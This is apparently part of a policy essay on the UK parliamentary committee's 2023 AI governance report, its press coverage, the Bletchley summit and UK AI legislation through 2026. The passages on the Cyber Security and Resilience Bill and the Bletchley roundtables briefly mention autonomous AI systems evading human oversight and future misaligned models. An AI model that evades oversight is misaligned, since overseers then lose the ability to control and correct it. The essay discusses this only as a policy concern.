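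There are good reasons to doubt that a pause is practical, because rival companies and countries would have to stop together and someone would have to check that they had. But most international rules on advanced AI face the same difficulties, and the MPs favoured such rules. Their remark that nobody can un-invent AI is also irrelevant, because a pause would leave existing systems in use. Even if a pause is impractical, that does not show that continuing development is safe.

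The MPs warned that established firms may use regulation against newer rivals. This is plausible, because a licence or a safety test may cost a start-up as much as it costs a large firm, which can afford it more easily.

The problem is more serious under some rules than others. A due regard duty would have imposed no direct cost on companies, and requirements that apply only to the largest models would fall mainly on the leading firms. The committee also missed the opposite risk, that large companies might lobby for weak rules. Microsoft, for example, had favoured broad principles and criticised the stricter EU plan.

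### A broad summit and a narrower forum

The committee wanted discussion at the Bletchley summit to be based on the twelve challenges, and invitations to go to "as wide a range of countries as possible". It also proposed a separate forum where countries with liberal, democratic values could protect one another against states and groups that would use AI against them.

Having two groups makes sense because they would do different work. Countries that distrust each other can still compare evidence about accidents that would hurt them all, but they are unlikely to share intelligence about each other's attacks. The MPs wanted to invite a wider range of countries than Sunak's language had implied. He had told the Liaison Committee that talks with "like-minded countries" were a sensible first step, and that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a long way off.

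The government did invite a wide range of countries to the summit, including China. The recommendation for a forum seems to have had less success, since Wiggin's account of the official reply covers the summit but not a forum.

### No Bill, and a late reply

King Charles III opened the new session of Parliament on 7 November 2023 with a speech that included no AI Bill. The next day, the committee questioned two officials: Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a director general at the science and technology department. On 10 November, the committee wrote to the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, according to UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications.

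The government formally replied on 16 November, 77 days after the interim report. A reply within the usual 60 days would have reached the MPs a week before the King's Speech. According to Wiggin, the government wrote that it did not want to rush to legislate and preferred to learn more about AI's capabilities and risks first. It had set up a Central AI Risk Function to monitor dangers, and an AI and Digital Hub within the regulators' forum. These partly answered the call for central coordination, but neither gave a regulator any new power.

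Donelan told the committee on 13 December that there would be no AI Bill that session. Clark asked why the government was not following through on the due regard duty it had said it expected to introduce. According to UK Parliament's transcript, she replied that "every Government will have to legislate eventually", but that acting too fast could lead to mistakes and stifle innovation.

Her answer was a better argument for delaying rules on advanced models than for delaying the duty on regulators to consider the five principles. The government had already published the principles, so it could impose the duty without knowing what future models could do. She could have defended the delay better by citing the white paper, in which ministers had said they would first see whether regulators applied the principles voluntarily, because in December 2023 it was too early to know.

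### The final report and Labour's promise

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, six days after Sunak called the election. It addressed its conclusions to "whoever is in Government after the General Election", returned to the twelve challenges and suggested how to tackle each.

The committee no longer asked for a Bill by a certain date. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the MPs wanted the next government to keep the current approach under review and be ready to introduce AI legislation. They also asked for quarterly reports to Parliament, each of which, according to Gilbert + Tobin, would assess whether developments in AI had met the government's own criteria for legislating. The request was modest but useful, because a government that kept putting off a law would have had to defend its decision every three months.

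The Labour government replied on 10 January 2025. It agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also planned to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Burges Salmon expected the consultation that spring.

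Labour proposed a different law from the one Clark's committee had wanted in 2023. The committee's due regard duty would have bound regulators in every field but not developers, whereas Labour planned to bind a handful of developers. Such a law could reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by an advanced model, but it would do little about a biased hiring tool built on older technology.

### UK AI legislation in late 2026

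The UK has no dedicated AI Act, and the government has no timetable for one. Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026 that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Existing laws, such as those on data protection, equality and consumer protection, still apply to AI, and specialist regulators enforce them.

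In September, over 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to risk. Business Quarter reports that ministers replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, much as their Conservative predecessors had in 2023.

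The most detailed criticism came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's protections. For example, the UK had no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous development. The lack of a statutory power of access was the weakness in Sunak's voluntary approach, and it remained nearly two years after Labour promised to put the institute on a legal footing.

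The nearest thing to AI legislation is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass. The Bill mainly toughens security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. In October, ministers said they would explore using it against AI risks, including autonomous systems evading human oversight. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

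The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, and accounts of its reach differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help officials understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Much will depend on the detailed regulations, which the government plans to write after consulting industry. Burnham accepted that the Bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

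His main plan is a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI safety that he hopes to reach during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. These are aims for negotiation and do not yet bind any company.

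The AI Security Institute has weakened Donelan's case for understanding the risks before legislating. The institute's leaders warned Burnham in a letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress "may only become available once it is already under way" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the G20 leaders meet in November 2027.

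## How press and policy specialists received it before Bletchley

Most news outlets covering the interim report focused on the proposed AI Bill and the danger of the UK falling behind the EU and the United States. The committee's own press release, published by WiredGov as *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, lists all twelve challenges before the proposed legislation.

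### The coverage of 31 August

The BBC's *Pass AI law soon or risk falling behind, MPs warn* and The Guardian's *Britain must become a leader in AI regulation, say MPs* opened with the need for a new law. The table compares them with coverage from three other outlets.

| Outlet | What it led with | An inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Sunak's plan to lead on AI regulation was at risk without a new law in November | Credited the report with a comparison to GDPR that is only in the press release |
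| The Guardian | The UK should legislate or risk falling behind the EU and US | Misdescribed one of the white paper's five principles |
| The Independent | MPs had warned Sunak of the "12 biggest risks" of AI | Put quotation marks around a phrase that is not in the report |
| PoliticsHome | The government must address twelve challenges and legislate urgently to get ahead of competitors | Described the gap analysis as also covering liability for harm |
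| Computer Weekly | The UK should legislate in the next session or be "left behind" | Dated the coming King's Speech to November 2022 |

The committee's warning about Europe was sound, since the EU was in the final negotiations on its AI Act. Its warning about the United States was weaker, because the MPs had only a non-binding blueprint and a senator's plans to support it. The committee's press release nevertheless described both the EU and the United States as "pressing ahead with legislation". The Guardian reported the details about the blueprint and the senator's plans.

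The Independent listed the challenges accurately but called them "risks", which is a poor name for some of them. International coordination is a task, and the open-source challenge is a choice between two policies that each have advantages.

Computer Weekly had the most detail on regulation. It reported Clark's warning to the political parties not to turn AI governance into an election issue, because investors might hold back if they thought the rules were temporary. It also cited legal analysis by the data rights agency AWO for the Ada Lovelace Institute. AWO found that data protection and equality law often fail to protect people in poorly regulated fields such as recruitment, or to give them an effective remedy. Many people can enforce their rights only by going to court, which is slow and expensive. This was useful context because the committee's report did not include redress in its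 list of challenges.

None of the five articles quoted a reaction to the report from anyone outside the committee and the government. PoliticsHome mentioned only an earlier comment by Labour's Alex Davies-Jones, who had worried about "big players" in technology dictating the summit's discussions. The articles therefore do not show what Labour, techUK, the trade unions or AI safety organisations thought of the recommendations.

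### A right to challenge decisions becomes competition policy

The Guardian made the most serious mistake when it described the white paper's fifth principle, contestability and redress, as "the ability of newcomers to challenge established players in AI". The UK government meant people's ability to contest harmful AI decisions. Its example was a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists applicants automatically. Regulators could issue joint guidance telling such a company how to let applicants challenge the outcome.

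That principle does not concern competition between companies. Of the white paper's principles, fairness comes closest, since it covers "unfair market outcomes". Guardian readers would have thought the government wanted to help start-ups, and would not have learned that it had promised anything to rejected job applicants.

The newspaper also wrongly described the proposed duty on regulators as one to "follow" the principles, which made the Bill sound stronger than it was. Under the white paper, a regulator could consider the principles and still decide that its field needed no action.

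The Institution of Engineering and Technology, which had sent written evidence to the inquiry, repeated the mistake about contestability on its website, using the same wording about newcomers. It also called the committee's MPs "ministers". *Governing AI in the UK*, by the law firm CMS, correctly explains contestability as a route to challenge AI decisions.

### The government's first reply

The government did not tell journalists whether it would introduce a Bill. The BBC reported that the government was willing to consider further steps if necessary. A spokesperson pointed to the Bletchley summit, the white paper's "proportionate and adaptable approach" and the Foundation Model Taskforce. PoliticsHome printed the fullest version of this statement, which did not mention the twelve challenges or the gap analysis.

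The spokesperson also said that no other government had committed as much money to AI safety as the taskforce's initial £100 million. Three of the five outlets carried the claim without questioning it. But as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had noted, the government planned to spend this money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", partly to create opportunities for British innovation. Some of it was therefore for building and using AI, so the £100 million overstated the safety budget.

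### China and the "Christmas tree"

Reporters asked Clark whether the government should invite China to the summit. The Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, had arrived in China the day before the report came out, on the first visit by a British foreign secretary in five years.

Clark said that it would be beneficial "to have as many voices there as possible", but that countries should discuss some security matters in "a more trusted forum". The Independent put the first point more strongly, reporting that he thought it important to invite China. PoliticsHome stressed the second point, that the UK should talk to its allies about national security in private. All these accounts are consistent with the committee's proposal for a broad summit and a narrower group of democracies.

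The BBC also recalled an earlier interview in which Hugh Milward of Microsoft warned that a single AI law might try to do everything and become "a bit like a Christmas tree", on which everybody hangs their own issues. He was not responding to the committee, and his warning applies only partly to the Bill the MPs wanted, which they had called "tightly-focussed". But they had left its contents open beyond the due regard duty, and Clark told reporters that any legislation would need to be attuned to all twelve challenges. A Bill that tried to deal with music licensing, police cameras and biological weapons together would have been the kind of law Milward warned against.

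### Lawyers and professional bodies

Several of the specialists who wrote about the report had given evidence to the committee. Hayleigh Bosher, who had testified about copyright in May, summarised the report in *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* on The IPKat, an intellectual property blog. She disclosed that she had given evidence and did not assess the report. A post on DLA Piper's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, disclosed that Coran Darling and Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had also given evidence. The post compared the report's challenges to the labours of Hercules, predicted that they would form the basis of many discussions at Bletchley, and argued for common international technical standards.

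The law firm Burges Salmon had sent the committee a written submission, which it acknowledged in a post by Abbie McGregor, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2023). The post's summary of the report repeats as a finding that AI models tend to become less explainable as they perform better. The MPs' only source for that statement was Burges Salmon's own submission, so the report gave the firm's claim a parliamentary committee's authority without adding evidence for it.

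McGregor also wrongly described the committee as recommending legislation "rather than" reliance on existing regulators. The MPs wanted to keep those regulators and give them a new duty. The post added that the report did not say whether a final one would follow, although the committee had promised a further report in the introduction.

Other specialists mistook the committee for part of the government. The error appears in the headline of Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report* (2023) and in Myerson Solicitors' *UK AI Regulation* (2023). HR Magazine's *Enact AI laws or be overtaken by EU, MPs warn* referred to "the government's" committee.

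The confusion did most harm in Lewis Silkin's *The 12 challenges of AI governance*. The law firm took the challenges as a strong sign that the government was changing its approach and now seemed to favour a more comprehensive regime. But a select committee's criticism of a policy doesn't show that ministers have abandoned it, and they had not. A business that relied on the article might have prepared for rules that nobody in government had proposed.

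The Society of Chemical Industry took an unusual angle in *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI* (Cozier, 2023). The headline mentions only the existential challenge, on which the MPs had been most guarded, although they had asked for international cooperation on all twelve challenges.

Two readers were much harsher in comments under Bosher's post. One wrote that the report read "like the results of a Google search" and discussed its subjects superficially, "as if at a dinner party". This reader complained that it had no real discussion of surveillance, automated trading, the courts, lethal weapons or the teaching of young children. The criticism is unfair about surveillance, since police facial recognition takes up most of the privacy challenge, but fair about trading and the courts. The other reader pointed out that the privacy challenge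 barely covers how companies profit from personal data, such as the information that cars collect about their drivers. None of the law firms mentioned this gap.

### A second committee on copyright

Another Commons committee, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, had taken a firmer line on copyright in *Connected tech* (2023), agreed on 18 July and published on 30 August, the day before the interim report. *Abandon artificial intelligence copyright exemption* (2023), from IFACCA, an international federation of arts councils, summarises the committee's main warning. The committee said the government's original plan to exempt text and data mining from copyright risked reducing the arts to mere "inputs" for AI and showed that ministers did not understand what the creative industries needed.

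Clark's committee had written that creators' rights must be enforced, but it did not say whether an exemption would be wrong. *UK committee report calls for accelerated AI governance regime* (2023), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covered the committee's report alongside one by culture MPs. It quoted the culture MPs as saying that developers must not have "free use of existing music, literature and works of art".

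The two committees' work overlapped. Kevin Brennan, a Labour member of the culture committee, joined Clark's committee for its copyright hearing on 10 May, according to the Science and Technology Committee. UK Music's chief executive gave evidence that day, and the culture committee also drew on his view that the exemption would be a "green light to music laundering". The committees' similar sympathies therefore carry less weight than they would if the inquiries had been independent.

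### What the summit took up

The Bletchley summit concentrated on two of the twelve challenges, existential risk and international coordination. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, attendees considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

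The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* went further into the question of existential risk than the MPs had. One group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule out such a threat from future models that were misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), misused or poorly controlled. It added that more substantive action might be suitable in the near term.

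The countries present signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to cooperate on frontier AI safety. The declaration also briefly named bias, privacy, transparency, accountability and deceptive content as matters to address, but did not set out what anyone would do about them. The practical agreements were about advanced models. According to the UK government, governments and companies agreed a plan for testing these models before and after release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead a report on the state of the science.

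Employment got less attention. When a journalist asked Sunak whether the summit should have covered nearer risks such as job losses, he replied that AI was more of a "copilot" than a replacement for workers, much as Milward had told the committee. Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* reports his example of a benefits caseworker who prepares about 11 tribunal cases a week and could do the same work in an hour with AI. If he were right, one caseworker with AI could do the work of more than thirty, which is a reason to plan for job losses.

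The guest list was closer to what the committee had asked for. The declaration was backed by the European Union and 28 countries, only about a seventh of the world's states, but these included the main rivals in AI, the United States and China. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, had feared that organisers would leave out civil society. PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* quotes him as "pleasantly surprised" by the range of people involved, though he warned against treating the agreement as "job done".

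Others wanted domestic policy to follow. Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that effective governance "must be backed by legislation", and suggested using the King's Speech or a data protection Bill already before Parliament. The institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) had argued in July that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer without strong domestic rules to shape developers' incentives. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit* called for systems to deal with both AI's immediate effects and existential risk.

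### Clark's response

Clark called the summit a success, but wanted the government to treat near-term problems as urgently as frontier risks. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), issued as the summit closed on 2 November, he said that existential risk was "just one of the 12 governance challenges". He said the government should address bias, faked speech, the use of personal data and the unsettled question of open source "as a priority".

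His emphasis had changed since August, when he had told PoliticsHome that addressing the danger to human life could not wait. The positions are compatible, and the change made sense after two days of talks centred on frontier AI. He also found a weakness in the summit's main achievement, the companies' agreement to let governments test their models. If testers discovered something dangerous, he told PoliticsHome, the government would have to act, "but the mechanism for acting has not been determined". No British law set out what would happen if a model failed.

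Clark expected to put these points to Michelle Donelan at a hearing on 8 November. The committee questioned two other witnesses that day, so he raised the points with her in the Commons on 9 November, two days after a King's Speech with no AI Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), he said it was vital to deal with "the here-and-now risks of the AI being deployed already". He asked Donelan to think again about legislating before the election, so that the UK would not find "other people setting the rules".

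He cited the EU's AI Act and an executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October. The order was a weaker example than the Act, because a president can cancel an executive order without Congress, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025.

Donelan answered that the government should not rush, because it needed "to understand properly the risks that we are facing". She pointed to the new institute, the international scientific report and the agreement on testing models before release. All three mainly concerned frontier AI, but Clark had asked about systems already in use.
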